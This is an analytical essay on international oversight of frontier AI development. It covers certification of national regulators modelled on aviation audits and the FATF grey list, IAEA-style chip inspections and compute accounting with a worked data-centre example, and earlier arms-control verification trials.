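The IAIO would first agree on a minimum standard with national regulators. Trager and colleagues suggest, as an example, that each country license training runs above about 10^24 FLOP, companies that train models with large amounts of compute, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centre operators would have to account for the chips they bought, report customers who trained frontier models, and refuse to serve unlicensed developers. The compute figure dates from 2023 and is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so governments would probably set it higher today.

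Each country would write the standard into its own law, with some freedom over how. IAIO assessors would then review the law and the regulator's ability to enforce it, but would not normally inspect companies. Trager and colleagues describe the national regulator as a "firewall" that keeps a developer's secrets away from international staff. This arrangement also suits large developers, and two of the proposal's 12 authors worked at Microsoft. A country without a capable regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies, but the country would still have to impose any penalties itself.

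The certificate would cover the whole jurisdiction, so a careful company would lose foreign customers if its country were uncertified. That would give it a reason to press its government for better rules. In a certified country, a careless company would keep its customers until its own regulator acted.

Certified countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and they might also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. In a stronger version of the proposal, a country must write these restrictions into law to be certified. Governments often hesitate to punish a country that breaks an agreement, because each would rather let the others take on the burden. If the restrictions were already law, they would apply by default, and a government would have to act to spare an offender. Trager and colleagues believe trade law allows such restrictions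 on safety or security grounds if they are not arbitrary.

### What aviation audits measure

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, has audited national aviation authorities since 1999. By the end of 2024 it had audited 187 of them, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*. Auditors work through a standard list, which had 790 questions in that period, and calculate a score:

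score = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100

Countries that do not build aircraft can skip the questions about aircraft design. A country that skips 40 of the 790 questions because they do not apply, and satisfies the auditors on 510 of the other 750, scores 68%. A country without frontier developers could likewise skip much of an AI audit.

Anyone can compare countries' scores on ICAO's *Safety Audit Results* page, which also covers "significant safety concerns". ICAO cannot ground an airline, but the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses for itself whether a country meets ICAO's standards and can bar that country's airlines from operating in the United States. China and the EU have related rules.

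Scores have improved, though slowly and not everywhere. The average across 159 countries rose from 62.5% in 2014 to 68.7% in 2024, and ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation's progress and its most urgent challenge* puts it at 69% for 2025. Nigeria's score rose from 70.12% in 2023 to 91.45% in April 2026 after it fixed many of the problems auditors had found, according to Logistafrica's *Nigeria*. But when ICAO compared countries' latest audits with their previous ones, it found 50 improvements, averaging 21 points, and 39 declines, averaging 15 points. A certificate can therefore become misleading within a few years.

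Countries do much better on passing laws than on acting when something is wrong:

| Part of the oversight system | World, 2014 | World, 2024 | West and Central Africa, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 73.9% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Qualified technical staff | 48.5% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| Continuing surveillance | 58.6% | 63.1% | 48.5% |
| Fixing known safety problems | 55.1% | 57.1% | 35.7% |

The audits' effect on safety is harder to measure. Trager and colleagues note that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when governments founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. But aircraft and pilot training also improved enormously in those 75 years. ICAO compares the actual number of fatal accidents with the number it would expect if the accident rate had stayed at its lowest level from 1975 to 1999. That comparison assumes the rate would not have fallen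 further without the audits and related efforts, but ICAO partly credits technology for the improvement.

The audits are also infrequent. ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) counts 20 audits and other reviews in 2025, with seven more postponed. At that rate ICAO would need almost ten years to reach every member once. The official in charge of the programme wants to explore time limits for old results. An AI certificate would need to expire much sooner, because a regulator that could test last year's models may be unable to test this year's.

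### The grey list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Experts evaluate each country against 40 recommendations and 11 outcomes intended to show whether its system works in practice. If they find serious weaknesses and the country promises to fix them, the FATF may put it on a public "grey list" with an action plan and deadlines. Its "black list" contains North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. The FATF asks governments to make their banks end relationships with North Korean banks.

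In June 2026, FATF's *grey list* (2026) named 22 jurisdictions. Bulgaria, on the list since October 2023, had largely completed a ten-part plan by June, so the FATF arranged a visit to check that the reforms were real. It removed Bulgaria and three others in October, according to *International cooperation* (2026), a summary by Finland's financial regulator, Finanssivalvonta. Haiti, on the list since June 2021, has missed all its deadlines during a severe political and security crisis.

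Grey-listing carries no formal penalty, and the FATF asks banks not to cut off whole classes of customers, but banks often become more cautious anyway. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) found that listing reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP, as cited in White & Case's *The Economic Impact of FATF Grey-Listing*. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) estimated a fall of only 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP, or $325–650 million a quarter for a country with an annual GDP of $100 billion. This estimate is lower partly because the study tried to separate the effect of the listing from changes that banks had made in anticipation. Some earlier studies found little or no effect.

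Governments have good reason to avoid such losses, and many have changed their rules. Trager and colleagues cite FATF figures showing that 76% of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. They add that trends in money laundering itself are hard to measure. Lagarda and Verastegui likewise say that their results concern financial pressure and do not show a reduction in crime. The grey list is therefore much better evidence that a public verdict can lead governments to change their rules than that the new rules reduce crime.

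### Starting with peer review

Trager and colleagues argue that the IAIO would not need treaty powers, because the pressure to comply would come from national trade laws. They also suggest that a small group of countries could start the system and admit others later. The FATF began this way, with the G7 countries, the European Commission and eight other countries. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) points out that treaties were easier to agree when ICAO was founded, near the end of the Second World War. It recommends borrowing individual functions from such bodies instead of copying a single institution.

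The easiest function to borrow is the review of one government by others. OECD members already do this for economic policy and development aid. The reviewed government answers questions, officials from other countries interview its staff, and the OECD publishes a report. The G20 has no permanent staff but, unlike the OECD, it includes China. In 2016 the United States and China let each other and other countries review their fossil fuel subsidies in a voluntary G20 exercise that the OECD supported. Subsidies are much less sensitive than frontier AI, but the exercise is a useful precedent for two rivals accepting questions without a treaty.

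A first AI pilot could involve the EU, Britain, Japan and Canada. The EU would count as one jurisdiction, because the Commission enforces its rules for general-purpose models. Reviewers from the other three would assess:

- whether the regulator's list of frontier models and large data centres matches what outsiders can find
- whether it can legally obtain a developer's logs and test its models, and whether it has ever done so
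- whether its staff can repeat one of a developer's own tests
- how it handled a sample of past incident reports, from arrival to final action
- whether it checked that developers had fixed the problems it found

The EU and Britain would make an interesting pair for a pilot, because the EU has the legal powers and Britain has the experienced testers. A review based mostly on law would put the EU far ahead, while one based on completed tests might favour Britain. The participants would therefore have to decide what good oversight means, which is more useful than a ranking.

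Two teams could also review the same country separately to see whether they gave it similar scores. The pilot would involve no trade restrictions, so it could not show whether a threat of lost trade would change a reluctant government's behaviour. Britain could propose the pilot during its G20 presidency as a practical companion to the Manchester Compact. The other countries could go ahead even if the United States declined to take part.

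### Few developers and very large markets

Only a few countries host frontier developers, so governments would learn little about most frontier training by certifying all the others. Trager and colleagues reply that countries without developers still matter, because people there can run or copy powerful models, and because companies might move to places with weaker rules. This is a good reason to let every country join, but it doesn't justify assessing them all equally often. Assessors could begin with countries that have a frontier developer or a large data centre, and send the rest a short questionnaire.

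The United States would be difficult to classify because its binding rules for frontier developers come from individual states. Assessors could deny the country certification because it has no such national law. They could instead certify California alone, but a Californian company can train its models in a data centre in Texas.

If the IAIO refused to certify the United States, certified countries would have to reject goods whose supply chains include American AI. These would include many of their own exports to each other, because companies everywhere use American models. Customs officers also cannot tell by inspecting a gearbox whether a model helped to design it. Certified countries would hurt themselves if they cut off the supply of chips, since American companies design most of the advanced chips they need.

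The precedents offer little help, because in both of them powerful markets put pressure on weaker ones. The FAA can exclude a small country's airlines with little disruption to American travellers. Financial centres need a grey-listed country's banks less than that country needs theirs. Tom Keatinge of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), quoted in its *FATF Unveils New ‘Gray List’ Criteria, Easing Pressure on Poorer Countries* (2024), wants higher standards for the financial centres that "continue to facilitate global illicit flows".

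Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods, that the great powers' interests conflict more in AI than in aviation, and that the system could weaken or collapse if a few key markets left. They suggest giving the most advanced AI countries more say on the governing board, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology. That might persuade the United States and China to join, but it would also help them resist an unfavourable verdict.

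A milder penalty would be easier to use. Under international shipping rules, ships that have called at a noncompliant country's ports can face costly inspections and delays elsewhere. Governments could similarly require extra tests before their hospitals or ministries bought a model from an uncertified country. American companies would dislike the delay, but their customers would not lose the models altogether.

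### Rules that exist only on paper

The aviation scores for West and Central Africa show how far law and practice can differ. The same could happen with AI, since a government can copy another country's law in a few months but may need years to recruit people who can test a frontier model. Lagarda and Verastegui review work by Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues, who argue that listing countries for weak controls on money laundering can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance.

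An average score can hide weak enforcement. If an AI audit had 20 questions about law and 20 about practice, a country that passed all the legal questions and half the practical ones would score 75%. Assessors should require a minimum score on each part and fail any country that has had reason to use its main powers but never has.

Both existing bodies are trying to assess more than paperwork. FATF (2025) reports that its new round of evaluations, which began with Belgium and Malaysia, puts more emphasis on results. ICAO has trained more than 110 auditors to distinguish between having a formal process and using it meaningfully. This would be harder for AI assessors, because researchers do not yet know which forms of oversight reduce harm. Assessors could check whether a regulator tested a model and followed up on the result, but not whether doing so reduced harm.

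If the firewall keeps assessors from ever seeing a developer's records, they also have to trust the regulator's account of them, and a government that wants to protect a national champion has little reason to be strict. Trager and colleagues would let countries with frontier developers run their own checks on other jurisdictions, as the FAA does. Assessors could also read a random sample of the regulator's files under strict confidentiality. Checking whether the files matched what was happening in a data centre would require an on-site inspection, which the IAIO would normally have no power to carry out.

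### The cost to poorer countries

Lagarda and Verastegui found that the fall in capital inflows after grey-listing was concentrated in emerging and developing economies. Countries that left the list recovered only 40–70% of the lost inflows, perhaps because banks are slow to rebuild ended relationships. An uncertified country could face something similar with AI. A small country with no frontier developer and too few officials might fail an assessment and lose access to chips its universities needed, although it posed little risk.

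The FATF has already had to correct this imbalance. FATF (2024) announced criteria that give priority to its own members, high-income countries and countries with financial assets above $10 billion. It will normally leave the least developed countries out of active review unless they pose a significant risk, and those it does review may get two years to make progress. The FATF expects the change to halve the number of low-capacity countries it lists in the new round. An IAIO could adopt a similar rule from the start, using the size of a country's data centres instead of its financial assets.

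Trager and colleagues mainly propose sharing the work. The IAIO's monitoring service would spare a poorer country the expense of building its own technical agency. Aviation is a model here too. After ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained its staff on site, and other countries donated courses. Small countries can also delegate some aviation oversight to a regional body, although they remain responsible for the result.

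The service would still need funding. Trager and colleagues expect pooling to reduce costs but do not set out a budget, and a country that depended on donations could lose its certificate if a donor lost interest. Countries that host frontier developers could pay most of the cost through a fixed contribution, since they earn the most from AI and the assessments would largely concern risks that begin on their territory.

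## An international body with inspection powers

The IAIO would certify a country without normally entering its data centres. A more demanding proposal would let international inspectors go in, count the chips and check how they have been used. The proposed body is often called an "IAEA for AI", after the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Guterres and the leaders of OpenAI drew the comparison in 2023.

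### How nuclear safeguards work

Nearly every state has promised by treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) counts ten exceptions. The states that made this promise must declare how much nuclear material they hold and where, including fuel for civilian power stations. Inspectors visit the declared sites, measure the material and compare the buildings with the declared plans. Cameras and seals help monitor the material between visits.

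The inspectors' main tool is a simple balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of highly enriched uranium, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg, it should finish with 520 kg. If inspectors measure 517 kg, the plant's operator has to explain the other 3 kg, which may be measurement error or residue in the pipes. The IAEA treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb, so its staff know how large a gap would be alarming. The agency cannot punish anyone, but its board can report a state to the UN Security Council.

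Before 1991 this system had a serious weakness. Inspectors in Iraq mostly checked the material that Iraq had declared, at the places where Iraq said it was. Iraq was also running a secret enrichment programme, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha, the research complex that the inspectors were visiting. Inspectors uncovered it only after the Gulf War, when the Security Council gave them much wider access. In 1997 the IAEA adopted a model Additional Protocol, under which states declare more and inspectors can visit more places and take environmental samples, such as dust containing traces of uranium. Each state decides separately whether to accept it.

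A state can also stop cooperating, and even the IAEA, with decades of experience, could not inspect Iran's enriched uranium without Iran's permission. As of June 2026, Iran had not told the agency how much of the uranium had survived American and Israeli attacks, or where it was (Kelly, 2026, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*). The agency estimated that Iran had held 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. The IAEA's head said that an interim accord with the United States entitled his inspectors to return, but an Iranian deputy foreign minister had just said there were no plans to admit them.

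### Checking chips instead of uranium

States could make many claims about AI that others might want to check. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) mentions the properties of a training run, the safety tests a developer applied, their results and the amount of computing used. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) works through three example goals, chosen to illustrate the available methods rather than to make the best treaty.

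The simplest goal is to know where the AI chips are. States would declare the data centres that hold them and keep a register of owners and locations. Inspectors would check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips and install cameras to show whether anyone moved chips in or out. New chips are fairly easy to track, since fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. Millions of older chips are already in use, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of them.

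A harder goal is to show that known chips are not carrying out a large training run. Compute accounting is the counterpart of the uranium balance here. A data centre logs what its chips did, inspectors check the log, and the operator then shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a breach. Inspectors could check the log by re-running some of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. An alternative to compute accounting is to limit the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips. Each group could still run a model that answers users' questions, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together.

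The remaining goal is to show that a model evaluation is authentic, meaning that the tested model is the one in use. Some chips have a protected area that runs only approved code, which could let a tester examine a model without copying it. This would confirm which model was tested, but the test might still be poor.

Scher and Thiergart concluded that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research, but that physical access could often substitute for immature technology. For example, in November 2024 they thought chips that could securely report their own location were at least two years away, but an inspector with a list of serial numbers could do much the same job immediately.

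The argument is strongest for verifying the location of chips. An inspector can see where a chip is but not what it is computing, so checking its use would also require access to logs, code and staff. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* accepts this and proposes putting American and Chinese inspectors inside the leading companies, with read-only access to internal messages and work logs. That would avoid much of the technical problem but would be very difficult politically. Companies that reportedly refused to let Britain's institute test their new models are unlikely to let a rival government read their internal messages.

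Scher and Thiergart also assumed that a state might be willing to spend billions of dollars to cheat. An agreement meant mainly to catch companies' mistakes and omissions could start with weaker methods.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues divided verification into checking declared work and looking for undeclared work in known or hidden data centres. They proposed six layers of verification for projects that use thousands of chips for months. Once fully built, each layer could in principle verify compliance alone, and the others would compensate if one failed.

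| Layer | What it could detect | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Activity that does not match the declared model, data or code | Basic versions common; versions secure against a state unsolved, and some chips might need replacing |
| Network taps, which copy data passing between chips | Traffic that does not fit the declared work | Could be added to existing chips; trusted devices and methods of analysis still needed |
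| Analog sensors, such as power meters | More computing than the operator declared | Could be added to existing sites; needs better models and separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any breach that staff know about, including hidden sites | Available now; effectiveness unclear |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between people's accounts | Available now; effectiveness unclear |
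| National intelligence | Hidden sites and other breaches | Already in use; other countries may be unable to check the findings |

These ratings are based on a literature review, 18 expert interviews and the researchers' own analysis, which are a reasonable basis for a list of options but provide no error rates. Baker and colleagues expected that a determined state could probably get around the three technical layers until research had advanced, and they called for pilots and for teams of testers who try to defeat the equipment. A government that wanted to start soon would therefore have only the three layers that depend on people. These may be less independent than they look, because workers who fear their own government might not tell the truth to either a hotline or an interviewer.

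*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording evidence of the data that passes between a data centre and the outside world, so that inspectors can later compare this evidence with the declared work. The method does not address undeclared computers.

Baker and colleagues warned that verification could expose secrets, slow innovation and concentrate power. They suggested requiring several parties to approve any enforcement step, which would be especially important for equipment that could shut down another country's chips.

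### A worked case: one declared data centre

Suppose a state declares a data centre with 20,000 advanced chips and says that no training run there used more than 10^25 FLOP in the past 90 days. The chips had 20,000 × 24 × 90 = 43.2 million chip-hours available. According to the operator's log, they spent 36 million serving users, 3 million on small training runs and 4.2 million idle.

At a peak of 989 trillion operations a second, the figure used earlier, a chip can perform about 3.6 × 10^18 operations in an hour. A run at the limit would need at least

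10^25 ÷ (3.6 × 10^18) ≈ 2.8 million chip-hours

or 6.5% of the total. Inspectors would therefore have to account for more than 93% of the chips' time to rule out a breach. The declared idle time alone would be long enough for one, so they would also have to confirm that the idle chips were idle. (Chips run about twice as fast in lower-precision number formats, so the agreement would need to say how those operations count.)

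Inspectors could use the operator's invoices, delivery notes and job logs to check whether its declaration is consistent. They could compare the chips bought with the chips declared, and the hours logged for users with the hours billed. But a consistent log may still be false, because the operator wrote it.

Counting the chips would set an upper limit on the computing available at the site. If the serial numbers match and the cameras show no new deliveries, the site had at most 43.2 million chip-hours. The count would not show whether or how the site used them.

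Power data gives inspectors limited evidence of what a site has computed. At one kilowatt per chip, as in the earlier example, the site should use at most 43.2 million kilowatt-hours. A reading within that limit does not rule out hidden work, because the energy needed for one operation varies with the data, the number format and the chip's settings. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured this variation on A100 chips, an older model. In the worst case, a power reading could not exclude hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's full capacity in its declared number format. The figure fell to 0.059 when inspectors could also re-run the declared work and impose the strictest other conditions.

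The 20,000 chips could perform at most 1.54 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. If the lower figure applied to them, inspectors could not exclude

0.059 × (1.54 × 10^26) ≈ 9 × 10^24 operations

which is just under the limit. Over 180 days the amount would double and exceed it, so power data could support other checks but not replace them.

Inspectors may learn more from the pattern of a site's power use than from the total. In a large training run, the chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, and the site's power use rises and falls with them. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), the same researchers looked for this rhythm in simulated readings from a single site meter. They detected at least 96% of training runs when the operator did not try to hide them, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. When the operator used the most effective of eight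 disguises, they still detected at least 87% from a full day of readings. They have not yet tested the method on a real data centre, and it would also mistake other equipment with a similar rhythm for a training run.

On a visit, inspectors could trace the cables to see which chips can work closely together, look for rooms or equipment missing from the plans, and interview engineers separately. They would rerun some of the logged jobs on trusted computers to find out what the chips had done. A matching result is good evidence that a job ran as declared, but the operator would have to supply the code and often the model.

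Suppose these checks account for 41 million chip-hours. The other 2.2 million could provide at most 7.8 × 10^24 operations, too few for a run above the limit. If the checks account for only 38 million, the remaining 5.2 million could provide up to 1.9 × 10^25 operations, and the inspectors would have to report that they could not rule out a breach.

Even the better result would apply to only one site. It would not show whether those chips had done part of a larger run spread across several data centres, whether the state had a hidden site, or whether a model trained below the limit was dangerous. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that checking totals such as training FLOP will not be enough, partly for this reason.

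### The conditional AI safety treaty

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would deal with danger more directly. Developers could carry out training runs above a compute threshold only if they passed three kinds of audit.

National AI institutes or other public bodies would audit the models at intervals during development, with much deeper access than customers have. They could also ask for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a model's risks stay below a set level. If an institute found a risk unacceptable, its government would have to make the developer pause.

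Security audits would examine how well a developer protects its model weights, code and data from theft. Governance audits would cover its risk procedures and safety culture, meaning whether staff put safety first in practice. The IAEA already studies safety culture at nuclear sites by reading documents and interviewing employees. Accredited private firms could carry out both kinds of AI audit.

Under the treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues, cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much computing each one used. Governments would check compliance through chip sales, customs and financial records, energy use and inspections. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international body might carry out the inspections to reduce suspicion between states, although each state would remain responsible for ordering a pause. They want the treaty to cover both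 military and civilian models and consider American and Chinese membership essential. Unlike some earlier proposals, theirs would not exempt an international research laboratory.

The security and governance audits could start first, because other dangerous industries already have them. The model audits depend on judgments that nobody yet knows how to make consistently. In 2024 three national institutes got three different scores for the same model on a reading test, and deciding whether a risk is "unacceptable" is much harder than scoring such a test. An institute might also have to stop its own country's most valuable company while a foreign competitor carried on. The treaty would need a rule for what happens when two institutes disagree, and probably a way for one country to request a second opinion on another's model.

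Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that governments may not accept such a treaty without evidence of concrete harm, so they want incident reporting to come first.

### Secrets and military sites

An inspector who can tell whether a training run took place may also learn how the developer did it. Scher and Thiergart suggest that in some futures a government might guard its AI code and model weights as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons.

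Inspections can be designed to limit what inspectors see. Power meters and limits on the connections between chips do not require access to code. Lawfare describes cryptographic methods that let one party run an agreed check on its private data and prove the result without revealing the data. Treaty rules can also restrict inspections. *Article X*, part of a draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It, would let one country request a "challenge inspection" when it suspects another of breaking the treaty. It would allow at most 20 of these a year in any country. Both countries would have to approve the inspectors, who could pass on only information relevant to the treaty.

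These are good answers for an established regime. But in its first years, the methods that reveal the least information would be the least tested, so inspectors would have to see more than their hosts would like.

Military use is a harder problem, and the nuclear precedent is little help. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows five states to keep nuclear weapons, including the United States and China, and these states admit IAEA inspectors only to civilian sites they have volunteered. An exact copy of the IAEA would therefore exempt the military programmes of the two countries that matter most for AI.

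The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would adjust the checks to a site's importance for national security. But if inspectors could not get enough assurance, the operator would have to switch off the chips. An army would be unlikely to agree to that for computers it relied on. A more plausible first agreement would cover civilian sites and require only a count of the chips at military ones. That would leave a known gap, which would grow if armies bought more chips.

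### Why chips are harder to track than uranium

Inspectors can detect when uranium has been diverted to a bomb because it is missing from the power station's stock. A chip can switch from serving customers to training a forbidden model without leaving its rack, so counting chips is not enough to detect misuse. People can also copy a finished model in minutes. This means an agency that tracks chips can detect an attempt to build a dangerous model but can do little about copies of one that already exists.

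Critics add that AI has no single scarce material to monitor, like enriched uranium. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) reply in *How to Catch a GPU* that the chip supply chain is narrow enough to serve the same purpose. Their argument is convincing for new chips, since TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only ASML makes the essential lithography machines.

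It is less convincing for chips already sold. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the roughly 20.2 million AI chips worldwide to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the others, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. That would be enough to fill 50 data centres the size of the one in the worked case.

Progress in algorithms makes this gap more serious because it lets developers use smaller sites, which are harder to find. Satellite images reliably reveal data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips, because these sites need distinctive cooling equipment. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. If the trend cited by Ho and colleagues continues, a training run that needs 10,000 chips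 today would need 1,000 in 2028 and 100 in 2030.

Supporters can answer that a chip in a monitored building stays monitored no matter how little computing a dangerous model needs, so governments that register chips early will depend less on finding hidden ones later. Monitoring would still cost more, because governments would have to watch more sites, including smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden computing to be the first part of such a regime to fail, and I find that persuasive.

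The agency would also struggle to hire. According to AMC Insights (2026), nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000–130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000–3 million. Chemical weapons inspectors still largely follow procedures from 1997, whereas AI inspectors would have to revise theirs continually. However, inspectors don't need to be able to build a frontier model to count chips and read meters. The agency could train ordinary inspectors for most visits and borrow specialists from national AI institutes to examine code.

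### What one volunteer site could try now

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates data-centre inspections as possible today, though they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. No government appears to have trialled this kind of verification at a whole data centre in 2025 or 2026, and the published experiments are much smaller.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (September 2026), Gargiulo and Kulp measured the electric current going into a single H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of the chip running 17 language models and 25 other kinds of program. Their software distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy using only the current, even for models that were new to it.

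Two months later, Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried an approach closer to nuclear safeguards. He recorded the same type of chip doing its declared work, then used software to flag anything that differed from those recordings. The software flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained undeclared training. In a separate day of monitoring, it detected all 188 training episodes hidden among declared work, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

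These results are impressive for one chip running a very small model. If every chip in a 20,000-chip data centre had its own sensor and the same false-alarm rate, inspectors would receive about 2,300 false alarms an hour, so they would need a way to combine the signals. An alarm also shows only that the chip did something undeclared, which could be a harmless change of plan. More worryingly, the monitor sometimes missed the training when the original recordings were incomplete or contaminated. Inspectors would need to watch the recordings being made and regularly test the monitor with training they had started themselves.

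Larger trials are under way. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the engineering firm's pilot, which uses network taps and re-runs declared work on a rack of H200 chips. It also reports that the start-up Lucid Computing is testing verification equipment on racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team chooses the attacks on the equipment and publishes the results, including failures.

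A volunteer site could try most of the worked case now. A publicly funded research computer would be a good choice because it holds fewer trade secrets than a company's data centre. Its operator could declare the chips, let inspectors from two countries count them, install an independent meter and account for a month of chip-hours. The inspectors could then re-run some jobs that used open-weight models, since this would expose no valuable code. They would learn how long an inspection takes and how much of the chips' time they can explain, but not whether they could find a site a government had hidden.

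Commercial data centres may have a more practical reason to volunteer. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips, so a buyer that can prove where its chips are may find it easier to get more. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests checks such as live video tours, in which an auditor tells staff where to point the camera, and audits of how much computing a cloud company provides to each customer. It presents export controls as a chance to test methods that a later AI treaty could use. Such checks would give American officials practice in inspecting other countries' data centres, but China would want the same methods applied to American ones.

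## How arms-control monitoring was tested before treaties

Arms control has a long record of inspection trials, although one at a volunteer data centre would be new for AI. Before governments banned nuclear tests and chemical weapons, they spent years rehearsing how to monitor the bans. Scientists exchanged earthquake data as they would under a test ban, and chemical companies hosted mock inspections at their plants. Britain and Norway later rehearsed verifying warhead dismantlement for a treaty that governments have not yet negotiated.

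### Seismic tests before the nuclear test ban

An underground nuclear explosion shakes the ground much as a small earthquake does, so governments need a network of seismic stations to detect one. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) recounts how experts argued over such a network in Geneva in 1958. Britain proposed 160 to 170 stations on land, but the network was never built. Even with these stations, some events would have remained that only an inspection could explain. The Soviet Union expected about 20 such events a year and the United States about 100.

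After a meeting in 1973, the Swedish researchers Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson concluded that occasional meetings would achieve nothing. In July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva created a standing Group of Scientific Experts, with members from both sides of the Cold War. Its members had to agree unanimously on every procedure and report (North and Stead, *The GSETT-3 Experiment and the Prototype International Data Center*). The group ran three large tests, mainly using natural earthquakes.

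| | 1984 | 1991 | From 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 15 October to 14 December | 42 days of data, between 22 April and 9 June | 1 January 1995 to February 2000 |
| Countries | 37 | 34 | 60 by August 1996 |
| Stations | 75 | 60 | 43 primary and 90 auxiliary by August 1996 |
| Data sent | Figures read from recordings | Figures and segments of recordings | Continuous recordings from primary stations, segments on request from auxiliary ones |
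| Data centres | 3 | 4 | 1 |

In 1984, analysts in each country read a few figures from their recordings, such as when a wave arrived and how strong it was, and sent them over the slow telecommunications network that weather services used. Centres in Moscow, Stockholm and Washington then worked out where and when each event happened.

The official report, published in French as the Conference on Disarmament's *Quatrième rapport* (1986), describes the problems. Only 74% of data messages reached the centres at first, and 83% after the centres asked again for missing ones. The rate was 96% for Europe but 40% for Peru, which sent only 33 messages. Some countries joined too late for the weather network to prepare for their messages. The organisers allowed two weeks to set up communications and afterwards recommended at least six. Quarry blasts and swarms of small earthquakes overloaded some analysts,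 and one Antarctic station recorded 1,044 eruptions of Mount Erebus.

The experts still considered the test very successful, because nobody had run such a system before. They disagreed about its purpose. According to a progress report to the Conference on Disarmament (1986), some delegations wanted to link the work to progress on a treaty, while others thought this was outside a scientific group's responsibilities.

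For the 1991 test, countries also sent segments of the recordings themselves, so analysts elsewhere could check the figures. The group prepared with a communications experiment in late 1990 and then a week-long trial by 24 countries, according to a later Conference on Disarmament report. This preparation seems to have helped, since fewer than 2% of about 36,000 messages contained format errors.

The analysis went less well. Centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington studied the same data and compared their lists every day, but all four had reported only about 40% of the events in the final bulletins, according to preliminary results published by the Conference on Disarmament (1991). Analysts matched fewer than half of the reported wave arrivals to an event. About half the stations were in or near Europe, so the network detected many small European quarry blasts but covered Africa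 and South America poorly.

Reconciling four sets of results was so complicated that the group changed the design to a single centre. Its location in Arlington, Virginia, could have made other countries suspicious, but scientists from more than 30 countries helped to develop, run or evaluate it, and participants could obtain the raw data as well as the conclusions. The end of the Cold War also helped by removing old objections to sharing continuous recordings.

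The group decided on its third test in 1993, and the conference began negotiating a test ban treaty in January 1994 (Mykkeltveit and Baadshaug, *Norway's NDC*, 1996). Under their mandate, reproduced by the Acronym Institute, the negotiators were to take the group's work into account. From January 1995 the Arlington centre analysed data every day and published a list of events within 48 hours. Software drafted the list, but analysts still had to correct it. By 2000, they were rejecting about half of the events the software proposed, and about a tenth of the events in the final list were ones the software had missed.

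The treaty kept the test system's single centre, the national centres that supplied it and the division into primary and auxiliary stations. It added sensors for sound in the air and the oceans and for radioactive material, which the test system had proved flexible enough to handle. The choice of stations changed much more. The group had expected the treaty to adopt most or all of its 90 auxiliary stations, but by August 1996 only 38 of the 120 that the treaty planned were taking part in the test. The Conference on Disarmament's *Rapport du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques* (1996) explains that the treaty needed more even coverage than the test, which had relied on available stations, too many of them in North America, Europe and Australia.

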